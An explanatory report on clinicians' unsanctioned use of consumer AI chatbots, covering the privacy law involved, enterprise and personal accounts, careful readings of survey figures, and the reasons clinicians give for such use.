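# Unsanctioned use of consumer AI chatbots by clinicians, and the patient data it exposes

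## What unsanctioned chatbot use is, and how consumer and approved accounts differ

Clinicians use general-purpose AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, to draft letters, summarize notes, look up rare conditions and talk through diagnoses. Each chatbot uses a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a typed request, or prompt. The model runs on the provider's servers, so whatever a user types or pastes leaves their device. Many hospitals now supply such tools under contract. But some doctors, nurses and other staff use chatbots their hospital has not approved, often through personal accounts, and some paste in patient information.

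Shadow AI is the common name for AI tools that people use at work without their employer's approval or knowledge. The name comes from shadow IT, an older term for the private messaging apps, file-sharing accounts and devices that staff bring into their work unofficially. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre classes shadow AI as a form of shadow IT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Shadow IT is familiar in hospitals. Rader and Brownstein (2026) write in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that clinicians photographed wounds on their own smartphones and sent the pictures over messaging apps before secure ways of sharing images existed.

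*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed written survey answers from 357 Swedish physicians, uses a stricter definition. A tool counts as shadow AI only if the hospital has not procured, endorsed or overseen it and it has not passed the conformity assessment that EU law requires for medical devices, including software intended for diagnosis or treatment. Read literally, this excludes a certified diagnostic app that a doctor buys privately and uses without telling anyone. It also ties the term to European device law. For patient data, the condition that matters is the employer's approval, because a hospital that approves a tool can settle by contract what the provider may do with the data.

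Petersson and colleagues also argue that shadow AI differs from shadow IT, because a messaging app only carries information while a chatbot produces reasoning and clinical suggestions. That difference matters for medical judgement, but the comparison with shadow IT still holds up fairly well for confidentiality. A wound photo in a personal messaging app and a case history in a personal chatbot account both give a patient's details to a company that has no obligations to the hospital.

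### Using AI, using an unapproved tool, and entering patient data

"Doctors are using ChatGPT" can mean that they use AI of any kind, including the hospital's own, that they use a tool the hospital has not approved, or that they enter patient data into an unapproved tool. Each group is a subset of the one before it, so a figure for one cannot be used for another. For example, Healthcare Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026) reports that 17% of surveyed healthcare workers admitted using unauthorised AI, but some of them may never have entered patient data.

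The Swedish answers show that the phrase covers a wide range of uses. One physician used ChatGPT to find clinical knowledge, which requires no patient information. Another entered a medical history, examination findings and test results to get a list of possible diagnoses, and described the data as de-identified, meaning stripped of the details that tied it to a person. Whether it was depends on what the history contained. A physician who entered information from complex radiology reports to produce letters that patients could understand did not mention removing anything. Petersson and colleagues collected the answers in December 2023 and January 2024, and included only physicians who already used AI in their work. The study is therefore good evidence of the kinds of use, but it can't show how common each kind is.

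Some employers write the distinction into their rules. Health New Zealand, the country's public health service, forbids staff to enter confidential patient information into unapproved tools or to use those tools for clinical decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Health New Zealand issues guidance on use of generative AI*. Staff who use generative AI in other contexts are responsible for that use. An approved tool is one that the employer has reviewed and permits for stated tasks, which may or may not include work with patient data.

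### The legal terms

The American terms come from the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The rule applies to "covered entities": health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and healthcare providers who send claims and similar transactions electronically. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule, and its *Summary of the HIPAA Privacy Rule* defines the protected data.

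Protected health information (PHI) is identifiable health information that a covered entity, or a company working for it, holds or transmits in any form. Health information without a name still qualifies if there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify the patient.

A business associate agreement (BAA) is the written contract that a covered entity must have before it passes PHI to an outside company working on its behalf. The contract lists what the company may do with the PHI, prohibits other uses except those required by law, and obliges the company to safeguard the PHI.

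HHS lists an independent medical transcriptionist who works for a physician as an example of a business associate. A chatbot provider whose model turns a doctor's notes into a letter does a fairly similar job. The law firm Holland & Hart, in *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026), treats such a provider as a business associate whenever it receives or maintains PHI on a hospital's behalf.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data, including health data, and divides responsibility between two roles.

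A controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data is collected, stored, used or disclosed. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *What is a Data Controller and a Data Processor?* that the controller has most of the duties under the GDPR.

A processor handles personal data for a controller and on the controller's instructions. A hospital that buys a chatbot service would normally be the controller, and the chatbot company its processor.

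Two organisations can also be joint controllers if they decide the purposes and means of processing together, according to the European Data Protection Board's guide *Data controller or data processor*. A doctor who opens a personal account has made no such arrangement on the hospital's behalf, so it is harder to say who the controller is. The GDPR may still apply after the patient's name is removed, because under the European Commission's *Application of the GDPR*, de-identified data remain personal data if anyone can use them to identify the patient.

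### One model, several accounts

A consumer account is a free or paid personal account with a chatbot provider, governed by the provider's public terms. An enterprise account comes with a contract between the provider and an organisation, which sets how the provider stores, uses and deletes the data. Clinicians can also use language models through functions inside the electronic medical record.

These routes can lead to the same model. When OpenAI (2026) launched its healthcare products in January, all of them ran on GPT-5.2. Hospitals could use it through a chat workspace called ChatGPT for Healthcare. Other companies could build it into their own software through an API, which lets one program connect to another. OpenAI lists Abridge and Ambience, whose products write up consultations, among its API users. Epic, which supplies medical record software to a large share of hospitals, uses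 various models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. A doctor may well not know which model drafted a given note, but this hardly matters for the patient's privacy.

*ChatGPT for Healthcare*, an OpenAI help page, lists what a hospital gets with the enterprise product: the option of a BAA, no training of models on its content, control over retention (how long the provider keeps prompts, files and answers), audit logs, and control over which staff may use which functions. These are the vendor's own descriptions, but a hospital can write them into a contract and hold the vendor to them. By contrast, the hospital is not a party to the terms of a doctor's personal account and has no log of what the doctor pasted there.

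Paying for a personal account does not make it equivalent to an approved one. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists the products for which the company will sign a BAA, and no ordinary personal subscription is among them. Even ChatGPT Enterprise qualifies only in a version with a "Regulated Workspace".

The same document shows that a user's settings affect whether the BAA covers their work. The BAA doesn't cover "Improved memory", which draws on a user's past chats, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter PHI when using it. The function is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, but a hospital's administrator can switch it on. The BAA also excludes scheduled tasks triggered by events in a connected app. A nurse who used the same model in an approved workspace all day could therefore be covered at some times and not at others, depending on which functions were running.

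However, a privacy setting cannot replace the contract. Users can tell ChatGPT not to train on their conversations, but Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher interviewed in USC Price School's *Why doctors using ChatGPT are unknowingly violating HIPAA*, says that opting out does not prevent the violation because the data have already left the health system. Kanter also calls OpenAI's servers "not HIPAA compliant." That description is now too broad, since OpenAI signs BAAs for several products, but her objection still applies to consumer accounts.

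One type of account now combines features of personal and institutional accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free version for individual doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States, who verify their licences through an outside service. OpenAI does not train on what they enter, and eligible users can sign a BAA in the settings menu. Users may not share PHI unless a BAA is in place and they have the authority to sign one. A doctor in solo practice presumably has that authority, but a salaried hospital doctor may not, because the hospital is the covered entity. OpenAI lets clinicians sign up even if their organisation already has the enterprise product. An account with a BAA can therefore still be shadow AI if the employer has neither approved it nor heard of it.

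The hybrid also uses the same login as the clinician's ordinary ChatGPT, with a menu for switching between the two. Holland & Hart describe a similar slip between devices, in which a clinician uses the hospital's covered chatbot on a work computer and later opens the same chatbot on a personal phone without the enterprise login. The screen may look identical, and the clinician may never realise that the prompt from the phone went to a company with no agreement to protect it.

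### An invented case: the discharge summary

Suppose a hospital doctor near the end of a long shift is discharging a 54-year-old woman with an uncommon disease. Her discharge summary, which tells her other doctors what happened during the stay, is full of abbreviations and drug names. The doctor opens a personal chatbot account on a phone, pastes in the summary and asks for a letter in plain language. A draft appears within seconds. The doctor reads it, corrects a line and gives the woman her letter.

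The case is invented, but the Swedish physician with the radiology reports did something very similar. The doctor saves effort when there is least to spare, and the woman gets an explanation she can read. It is less clear how much time such a draft saves. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, has published figures for an approved assistant inside Epic's record that drafts plain-language comments on test results. Clinicians who started from the draft saved an average of nine seconds per comment, and patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about their results. The press release reporting these figures gives no details of the comparison behind them. The doctor in the invented case probably saves more than nine seconds, because a letter about a whole hospital stay takes longer to write than a comment on a blood test.

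The case would have been different if the doctor had used a workspace that the hospital had approved for patient data. The model and the letter might have been the same, but the summary would have gone to a company under contract. It would also have been different if the woman had pasted in her own summary at home, because she would have been making a choice about her own data. Patients' use of chatbots is a separate subject. The letter's accuracy is also a separate subject, except where accuracy helps explain a rule, such as New Zealand's ban on clinical decisions with unapproved tools, or a clinician's reasons for using a chatbot at all.

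Ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the notes, are a borderline case. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that NHS England has issued guidance on adopting them safely. A scribe that a hospital has vetted and contracted for raises other issues, but a doctor who records the bedside conversation with an unapproved app on that same phone exposes the woman's data in much the same way as one who pastes in her summary.

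The provider may keep the summary for days or for years. It may also train a model on it, and that model might later reproduce it. Even if the doctor deleted the woman's name first, someone might still recognise her from her age, admission dates and rare diagnosis. The doctor, the hospital or both may have broken the law. Blocking the website, or having an approved tool one click away, may not have changed what the doctor did at the end of that shift. The woman is in no position to ask about any of this. As Kanter points out, only the clinician would know, along with the employer if someone reports it, so anyone who wants to learn how often this happens has to rely heavily on what clinicians are willing to admit.

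## How many clinicians use unapproved chatbots, and what the surveys measure

Published figures range from 15% to 86%, mainly because researchers asked different questions. The largest surveys measured clinicians' use of any AI, including tools that employers supply. Fewer surveys measured use of unapproved tools, and the main figure for how many staff enter patient data comes from about 79 people.

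### Any AI use

*Clinicians Are Adopting AI to Solve the Documentation Crisis* (Firmin-Guion, 2026) reports that 86% of clinicians in a May 2026 survey used AI daily or several times a week. Heidi, a company that sells an ambient scribe, surveyed 1,823 clinicians in 25 countries. Their tools included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but also scribes and medical reference products such as UpToDate and OpenEvidence, according to Healthcare Brew's *Clinicians are using AI without guidance. What are the risks?* A doctor who uses only a scribe bought by the hospital, several times a week, would therefore count toward the 86%.

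Heidi's respondents were also unusually keen on AI. Fewer than 2% had never used it, according to the company's own summary, *Pressure points* (Firmin-Guion, 2026). In a British survey four months earlier, 48% of general practitioners (GPs) had not used generative AI in their clinical work. Heidi's sample was also heavily Australian, with 772 Australians making up 42% of the total, according to *Australian clinicians use AI to cut paperwork load* (Mitchell, 2026). Heidi does not explain in its press release how it found its respondents. If it recruited them from its own users, the 86% describes people who had already chosen to use AI.

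According to the same release, 83% use AI without employer guidance, a formal policy or a recommended tool. This isn't a direct measure of shadow AI, because a hospital can license a product without issuing guidance on it, and a doctor in solo practice has no employer to give any.

For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association asked physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 which of 17 AI uses, if any, they "currently incorporate" into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one. The usual American figure of 81% is too high because it adds the 9% who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. One page of the association's report accurately describes the total as "any awareness or use", but its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives 81% as the share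 of physicians who use AI in their practices, "more than double" the 38% of 2023. The 2023 questionnaire had no option for uncertainty, so the fair comparison is between 72% and 38%, which is a little less than double. The often-quoted sample of 1,692 is also wrong for this question because it includes physicians who answered only other parts of the survey.

Even the 72% figure does not show whether physicians used unapproved tools. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which needs no patient data. The 28% who summarised patients' charts did need patient data, but they could have used a function in the hospital's own record software. When the association asked separately about privacy, 71% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using tools their institution had not provided, compared with 42% for institutional tools. Physicians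 can be concerned about tools they never use, so these answers do not show how many used them.

The UK has a better series, because overlapping teams have asked about 1,000 GPs much the same question three years running. Blease, Locher and colleagues (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*, asked whether GPs had ever used ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing AI, Google's Bard or another generative tool "to assist you in any aspect of clinical practice". One in five said they had. That figure includes GPs who had used a tool only once, for example to ask about a drug interaction, and it does not measure breaches of confidentiality.

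Blease and colleagues repeated the survey, now asking about "purposeful" use, in *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) and *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026). The ChatGPT and Heidi columns in the table below show the published counts converted to shares of all the GPs who answered.

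| Survey | GPs who answered | Any generative AI | ChatGPT | Heidi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 1,006 | 20% | 16% | not reported |
| January 2025 | 1,005 | 25% | 18% | 4% |
| January 2026 | 1,004 | 52% | 35% | 24% |

Scribes explain part of the jump in 2026. In 2025 GPs had to write Heidi in under "other", which probably lowered its count, whereas in 2026 it seems to have been on the list. ChatGPT was on the list every year, though, and its share doubled as well. (The 2026 paper gives the overall rise as 24 percentage points, but its own figures make it 27.)

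None of these surveys recorded whether the practice had approved the tool, but in 2025 the researchers asked about the employer's position. Only 3% of GPs reported a ban on generative AI, and 85% had not been encouraged to use it, so most of the GPs who used ChatGPT were probably neither following a rule nor breaking one. GPs who reported a ban were more likely to use the tools than GPs who reported none. However, only 35 GPs reported a ban, and a practice may have imposed one because its doctors were already using chatbots.

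### Unapproved use

In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer Health, which publishes UpToDate and sells an AI version of it, paid CITE Research to survey 518 full-time staff of US hospitals and health systems online. The respondents were 256 "providers", the company's term for clinical staff, and 262 administrators. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* describes the survey, and Healthcare Brew reported its finding that 17% of respondents admitted using unauthorised AI. The figure was 15% for providers and 19% for administrators, so 15% is the better number for clinicians. *Shadow AI* omits the exact wording of the question, so it's unclear whether a respondent would have counted a chatbot on a personal phone.

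Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* combines the 17% of survey respondents who had used an unauthorised tool with the 40% who had encountered one but not used it. The report describes the 17% as "additional", so the two groups do not overlap. But about 70% of the people in the 57% had only encountered such a tool, and quoting 57% as the share of staff using shadow AI more than triples the real result. Wolters Kluwer (2026) also rounded 17% up to "nearly 20 percent" in its press release.

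The press release adds that "one in 10" had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care, but does not specify whether this means one in ten of all respondents or of those who had used unauthorised tools. Fierce Healthcare took it to mean all respondents, which would be about 52 people, more than half of the 88 who admitted any unauthorised use. If it means one in ten of those 88, it is about nine people. Neither figure shows how many entered a patient's details.

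Wolters Kluwer also asked the users for their reasons. Almost half wanted a faster workflow, and about a third either had no approved tool or found that the approved one lacked a function they wanted. Wolters Kluwer's *How are shadow AI tools used in healthcare?* breaks the answers down by job. Among providers, 45% cited a faster workflow, 27% cited missing or inferior approved tools, and 26% cited curiosity or experimentation. Among administrators, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%.

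Only about 38 providers had used an unauthorised tool, so the 26% who were curious are ten people, and the 10% of administrators who were curious are five. With groups this small, the true gap in curiosity could be anything from zero to about 32 points. Wolters Kluwer's companion article, *Shadow AI* (2026), reports that 24% of the providers gave better functionality alone as their reason. That leaves 3%, or about one person, who used an unauthorised tool because there was no approved one. The company's report nevertheless attributes shadow AI largely to a lack of guidance or approved tools, although its clinical respondents more often complained that the approved tools were not good enough.

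A survey of unapproved use also assumes that people know what their employer has approved, and many don't. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that, among clinicians aware of their organisation's AI policies, only 51% knew of one that explicitly listed approved and unapproved tools. Alex Tyrrell, the company's chief technology officer, told Healthcare Brew that staff may have no clear idea which tools they are allowed to use. Some of the 83% who did not report using unauthorised tools may have used one without realising it.

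In the closest British equivalent, the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, the GPs' professional body, asked GPs where they had got their AI tools. Among 2,108 GPs, 13% used tools that their practice provided, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both, according to DJS Research's *Just over a quarter of GPs now use AI in the workplace* (2025). So 15% used at least one tool they had obtained themselves. The questions were part of the college's annual members' survey, which the polling firm Savanta ran between 28 July and 20 August 2025, according to the college's *RCGP GP Voice Survey 2025 Findings Report*.

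A self-obtained tool is not always unapproved. In the 2026 GP survey, 44% of respondents were partners, who own their practice, and a partner who picks a chatbot has arguably approved it. The survey's 15% is still probably the best figure for the UK, because it separates the two sources of tools and no seller of AI tools sponsored the survey (though Optum UK, a health technology company, part-funded the accompanying focus groups). It matches the 15% of American providers partly by luck, since the questions were so different. Both figures are at least about a year old, and if GPs' use of ChatGPT really doubled during 2025, the present share may be well above 15%.

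Jessica Lamb, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told Healthcare Brew that unapproved chatbot use is "much less of a problem now" because most organisations have an enterprise model and clearer rules. She was describing McKinsey's client companies, which may be better organised than most.

Black Book Market Research's *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* reports a much higher figure. Of the 136 front-line professionals surveyed in US health systems, 58% had used "generic AI tools (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, etc.)" for work at least once in the previous 30 days, and 39% had used them at least weekly. Black Book, a company that surveys users of health technology, also questioned 92 leaders. It published the results on 17 December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*.

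Black Book presents the 58% figure as a measure of shadow AI, which it defines as unapproved or informal use of generic tools. But the published result covers use of generic tools whether or not the employer approved them. A nurse who drafted an email with a hospital-paid copy of Copilot would count. So the 58% is better read as an upper limit on unapproved chatbot use in this group. Wolters Kluwer's report later repeated the figure as the share of staff who used "generic, free AI tools", but Black Book's release doesn't include the word "free", which would suggest personal accounts.

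Some even larger percentages describe organisations, not clinicians. In Black Book Market Research's *4 in 5 RSNA Radiologists Say Their Organizations Quietly Use "Shadow AI"*, 78% of 208 radiologists reported that their organisations used AI outside formal governance. A single tool in a department of forty would be enough for all forty to answer yes. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) covers a survey by the security vendor Imprivata, in which nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations at least sometimes deployed AI tools or agents without the IT department's formal approval. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 leaders had found a tool built with AI that handled patient data without IT's knowledge. This last figure involves patient data, but it concerns software that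 someone built rather than clinicians' use of chatbots. A leader also needed to find only one such tool to be counted.

### Patient data entered

Of the main surveys, only Black Book's produced a figure for patient data. Among front-line staff who had used generic tools, 17% said they "sometimes or often" included identifiable patient information in public tools, and another 27% answered "rarely, but it might slip". These are percentages of about 79 users, or roughly 13 and 21 people. Of all 136 front-line staff, about one in ten entered identifiable data at least sometimes. Including the second answer raises this to about one in four, but that answer is hard to interpret because it could come from a nurse who once pasted in a name or one who never has but thinks it could happen.

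*Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* handles this ambiguity better by separating definite from possible disclosures. Of 204 students who used generative AI, 37 had entered a patient's name, ID or address at least once, and 11 more said they might have done so unintentionally, for instance by copying and pasting, for a combined 23.5%. A larger share, 47%, had entered real medical data, whether or not they considered it anonymised. Answers to a question about "identifiable" information, such as Black Book's, depend on what respondents think identifies a patient, and someone who deletes the name and pastes in the rest may honestly answer "never". However, these figures cover students rather than qualified staff, and they do not separate approved tools from unapproved ones.

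*Physician Use of Large Language Models* reports how often identifiers appeared in more than 100,000 queries from physicians in China. A person's name appeared in 0.9% of the queries, an age in 0.3% and a date in 0.2%. These percentages are small next to the survey results, but they are shares of queries, not of physicians. If names were spread evenly across queries, a physician who sent 100 queries would have about a 60% chance of having entered at least one. Some of the names may not be patients' names.

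Whether clinicians entered patient information into chatbots can only be inferred from the tasks reported in the UK surveys. In 2026, 65 of the 522 surveyed GPs who used generative AI had used it to summarise a patient or draw up a timeline from earlier notes, which is hard to do without patient information. The researchers did not report whether those GPs removed names first or whose account they used.

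None of these numbers can support a national estimate. A national estimate would require asking a large sample of qualified clinicians specifically about unapproved tools, with separate questions about details entered with and without the patient's name.

### Sampling error, candour and sponsors

Even in a random sample of people who all answer truthfully, the result varies by chance. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Wolters Kluwer's 17% of 518 has a margin of 3.2 points, or roughly 14% to 20%. Black Book's 58% of 136 has a margin of 8.3 points, or roughly 50% to 66%. Black Book reports a smaller margin of 6.5 points for all 228 respondents, including the leaders. For the 17% of users who entered identifiable data, the range is about 9% to 25%.

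Chance therefore can't explain the gap between 17% and 58%. Differences in the questions probably explain much of it, and differences in who answered may too.

The ranges would hold for random samples, but these samples were not random. Recruitment for the GP surveys is unusually well documented. They ran on the professional network Doctors.net.uk and paid each participating GP with a £7.50 shopping voucher. During the 2026 survey, 9,392 GPs logged in and 1,116 people opened the questionnaire. Many of the others may have missed it because it closed after about 1,000 responses, but GPs interested in AI were presumably more likely to open it. Blease and colleagues acknowledge that digitally engaged GPs may be overrepresented.

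Men made up 49% of the 2026 respondents but only 42% of registered GPs, and more of them reported using AI (56%, against 49% of women). Reweighting the answers to match the register lowers the overall result by less than half a percentage point. Researchers can't correct for enthusiasm about AI in the same way, because no register records it. Petersson and colleagues' study of purposes had a response rate of about 64%, which leaves less room for this bias.

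Under-reporting, by contrast, lowers the figures. Wolters Kluwer's respondents had to admit to using something their employer had not authorised, and Blease and colleagues warn that some GPs may have been reluctant to disclose their use. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 41% of respondents knew of a colleague who had used an unauthorised tool, while 17% admitted doing so themselves. This gap could arise without concealment, because several people can know about the same user. If the true rate were 17%, a respondent who knew the habits of three colleagues would have about a 43% chance of knowing at least one user. Blease and colleagues cite a similar gap from a November 2023 survey of 938 UK public sector professionals, in which 45% were aware of colleagues using generative AI and 22% used it themselves. That question covered generative AI in general, which respondents presumably had less reason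 to hide. Employers' network records do not depend on what clinicians admit, but they miss whatever a doctor types into a personal phone on a mobile connection.

Wolters Kluwer and Heidi sell AI tools to healthcare organisations, and Imprivata sells security software, so all three sponsors stand to gain if hospital managers believe that staff are using AI without supervision. This does not make their numbers false. Wolters Kluwer's 17% is far below Black Book's 58%, and a company set on exaggerating could have asked a looser question. The commercial interest is easier to see in the presentation of Wolters Kluwer's report, which prints the 57% in large type beside the average cost of a security breach and ends with an invitation to explore UpToDate Expert AI.

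## What clinicians use them for and why

Clinicians mostly ask chatbots to write things or look things up. In *Artificial Intelligence Use Among Health Care Professionals*, Sezgin, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 524 American and British staff, just over half of them nurses, about the AI tools they had used at work in the previous 30 days. The percentages in the table come from this survey and cover all kinds of AI, including employers' own tools. Staff were not asked what they had typed in, so the last column is inferred from the nature of each task.

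| Task | All staff | Physicians | Patient data the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, such as notes and summaries | 37% | 45% | The clinical content of the visit or record |
| Searching or summarising literature | 30% | 42% | None |
| Clinical decision support | 24% | 44% | None for a general question, a case history for a second opinion |
| Drafting messages to patients | 13% | 17% | None for a template, the relevant results or history for a personal reply |
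| Translation and language support | 9% | 8% | Whatever the text contains |

Literature questions and general explanations for patients are the safest uses. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* describes a user who asked for a short summary of what a spider angioma (a small cluster of widened blood vessels) is, for patients of a children's skin clinic. The user typed the request into the centre's secure chatbot, but it would not have exposed any patient's data in a personal account either.

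Letters vary more in the patient details they need. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* gives an example referral letter for knee pain that uses the patient's demographics, relevant history and current medication. A reply to a complaint needs an account of what happened to one particular person, which is probably harder to disguise than the details in a knee pain referral. In the 2025 survey by Blease and colleagues, six of the 249 GPs who used generative AI wrote in that they used it for complaints.

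Clinicians can translate a leaflet without entering any patient data, but translating a discharge letter exposes everything in it. The same is true of rewording, which one GP in that survey used to remove jargon from material for patients.

To get a second opinion on a diagnosis, a doctor has to give the chatbot the patient's history, findings and test results. Second opinions are most useful in unusual cases, where the patient is also easier to recognise from these details.

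Summaries need the most patient data because the record itself is the input. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital that built an assistant into its own record system. Over five months, 1,028 people used it, and 37% of their interactions were for retrieving information and 27% for summaries. *Physician Use of Large Language Models* covers queries from physicians in China who reached their chatbot through a separate website. About 60% of their queries concerned medical research and 12% concerned clinical practice, and more than half of the clinical practice queries were about basic medical science. The two groups differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but clinicians plausibly ask for summaries mainly when they don't have to copy the record into the chatbot first.

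None of these tasks requires the patient's name, which the doctor can add to the finished letter. But removing it from the source text takes time and attention, and doctors usually use chatbots to save time. Only 2.7% of the Chinese queries contained sensitive information, mostly in writing and editing tasks. The researchers looked for personal identifiers, so they might not have counted a detailed case history without any.

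### What Swedish physicians described

The Swedish study by Petersson and colleagues gives the most direct account of how physicians use unapproved chatbots. A polling company invited 557 physicians from its panel of health professionals and offered each about $148 to complete a questionnaire. Its four open questions asked how AI had changed their work, which functions would make it easier, what had influenced their decision to use AI or not, and what hindered AI in healthcare. None mentioned unauthorised tools. When the researchers first coded the 357 sets of answers, they noticed physicians describing such tools anyway, so they restarted the coding with this in mind.

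They sorted the uses into four categories:

- **Clinical work and decision-making.** Physicians treated the chatbot as a colleague with whom to discuss possible diagnoses, particularly for rare conditions and puzzling symptoms. One wrote that it worked better in English than in Swedish.
- **Administrative work.** This covered documentation and communication, including the patient letters drawn from radiology reports.
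- **Research and professional development.** Physicians used chatbots to keep up with their field, though some worried that younger colleagues would come to depend on AI and never build up experience of their own.
- **Technological interest and curiosity.** Several had programmed their own tools, mostly through ChatGPT, to see what they could get out of it.

Physicians mainly used ChatGPT, and Petersson and colleagues write that the physicians did so through personal accounts and private devices. None of the questions the researchers list concerned accounts or devices, so the claim must rest on what physicians happened to mention or on the researchers' inference. It is plausible because the hospitals had not procured the tool.

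The study cannot show how common unauthorised use is. It left out physicians who did not use AI, and the introduction to its questionnaire counted image recognition and smart wearable devices as AI, so a radiologist who used only the hospital's certified software could take part. Petersson and colleagues do not report how many of the 357 participants described an unauthorised tool. The answers are also almost three years old and predate the healthcare products that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

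Petersson and colleagues rank the uses by their exposure to EU device law. Diagnosis is the most exposed, while administrative uses fall in "gray zones". The order is often reversed for confidentiality. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a rare disease may reveal nothing about the patient, but one who asks it to turn a radiology report into a letter has to share the report.

### Why staff turn to an unapproved tool

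Time pressure and curiosity mainly explain why clinicians want to use a chatbot. They choose one their employer has not approved because the employer offers nothing, offers something worse or is slow to buy, or because they do not know the rule or have decided to override it.

The evidence for time pressure is good. In Blease and colleagues' 2025 GP survey, 71% of users said generative AI reduced their workload. In the focus groups for the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, GPs named saving time as the greatest benefit, and said they used that time mainly to rest and work less overtime, not to offer extra appointments. The most striking claims are about scribes, though. In the RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025), the press release for the same study, one senior GP said a scribe saved about an hour of administration a day. A chatbot that needs pasted text presumably saves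 less. An approved tool of the same quality would save just as much time, so time pressure alone can't explain why anyone uses an unapproved one.

Curiosity seems to explain clinicians' first weeks of use better than their continued use, since those who were only experimenting would probably have stopped. On the Chinese platform, the share of queries about healthcare rose from 60% to 78% within the first 15% of physicians' query sequences, as they moved on from recipes, poems and greetings. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* reports that use of an approved chatbot settled in a similar way over two months, as clinicians moved from clinical reasoning towards documentation, summaries and communication.

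The evidence is weaker than one might expect for the explanation that managers and vendors offer most often, which is the lack of an approved tool. In the survey by Sezgin and colleagues, 40% of staff used a personal tool or account for work, 26% used a separate tool approved by their employer, and 24% used AI inside their work systems (respondents could choose more than one). In the 2025 surveys, only 15% used self-obtained or unauthorised tools. Growth in use may explain some of the gap. But Sezgin and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online panel whose members are probably at ease with new software, and employers may have allowed some of the personal tools.

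Doctors and nurses used approved tools at similar rates, but 60% of doctors used personal accounts, compared with 31% of nurses. This rough comparison suggests that lack of an approved tool wasn't the main reason for using personal accounts, since doctors' higher personal use didn't come with lower approved use. Sezgin and colleagues still suspect that demand has outpaced approved access, but they acknowledge that their design can't establish whether access drives use or keen users seek tools out. For the 77 respondents who named lack of access at work as the main limit on their use of AI, not having a tool seems to have meant using AI less, and not necessarily turning to a personal account.

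A 2025 survey by Elsevier, a publisher that also sells AI tools to clinicians, points the same way. It covered 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries, according to HLTH's *Elsevier Survey Reveals Growing Clinician AI Adoption Despite Trust and Training Gaps* (2025). Among those who used AI, 97% had used a general tool such as ChatGPT and 76% a specialised clinical one, as Clinical Services Journal's *Clinicians’ AI usage and optimism grows despite concerns around trust and reliability* reports. At least 73% must therefore have used both. Access to a specialised tool does not rule out use of a general one, though some clinicians may have tried ChatGPT before they had anything else, and the figures do not show which tools had been approved or by whom.

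Clinicians may plausibly turn to unsanctioned chatbots because the approved tools are worse or slower, but very little evidence supports this. The main figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's question about reasons and is based on about nine people who wanted better functionality.

Slow procurement is even harder to test as a reason, because clinicians notice that a tool is missing without seeing the purchasing delay behind it. Petersson and colleagues give slow procurement a large role, but in their table of reasons for shadow AI, they mark only curiosity as a finding from the Swedish answers. Lengthy approval processes and the lack of a formal AI strategy come from earlier literature, which they describe as predominantly conceptual, and none of the physicians they quote mentions either.

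The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, commissioned interviews with 17 doctors between August and October 2024. According to the GMC's *Understanding doctors' experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*, those who used generative AI had generally found it and worked out how to use it themselves, whereas employers had often introduced the diagnostic and decision-support systems. Where employers had not provided generative AI, they may have been slow to procure it or may have deliberately waited.

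### Not knowing a rule, and breaking it

Many clinicians do not know their employer's rules on AI. In a 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey, 27% of doctors and nurses were aware of AI policies at their workplace, up from 21% in 2025. Nurses were more likely to be aware (36%) than doctors (21%). Only about 14% of all respondents knew of a policy that listed approved and unapproved tools. The company's web page gives no sample size for these results, and the 44% who answered "no" may include people whose employer had no policy.

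Trainees may know even less about AI policies. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 94% of respondents were unaware or unsure of their health system's policies, although only 49 of 347 eligible trainees responded.

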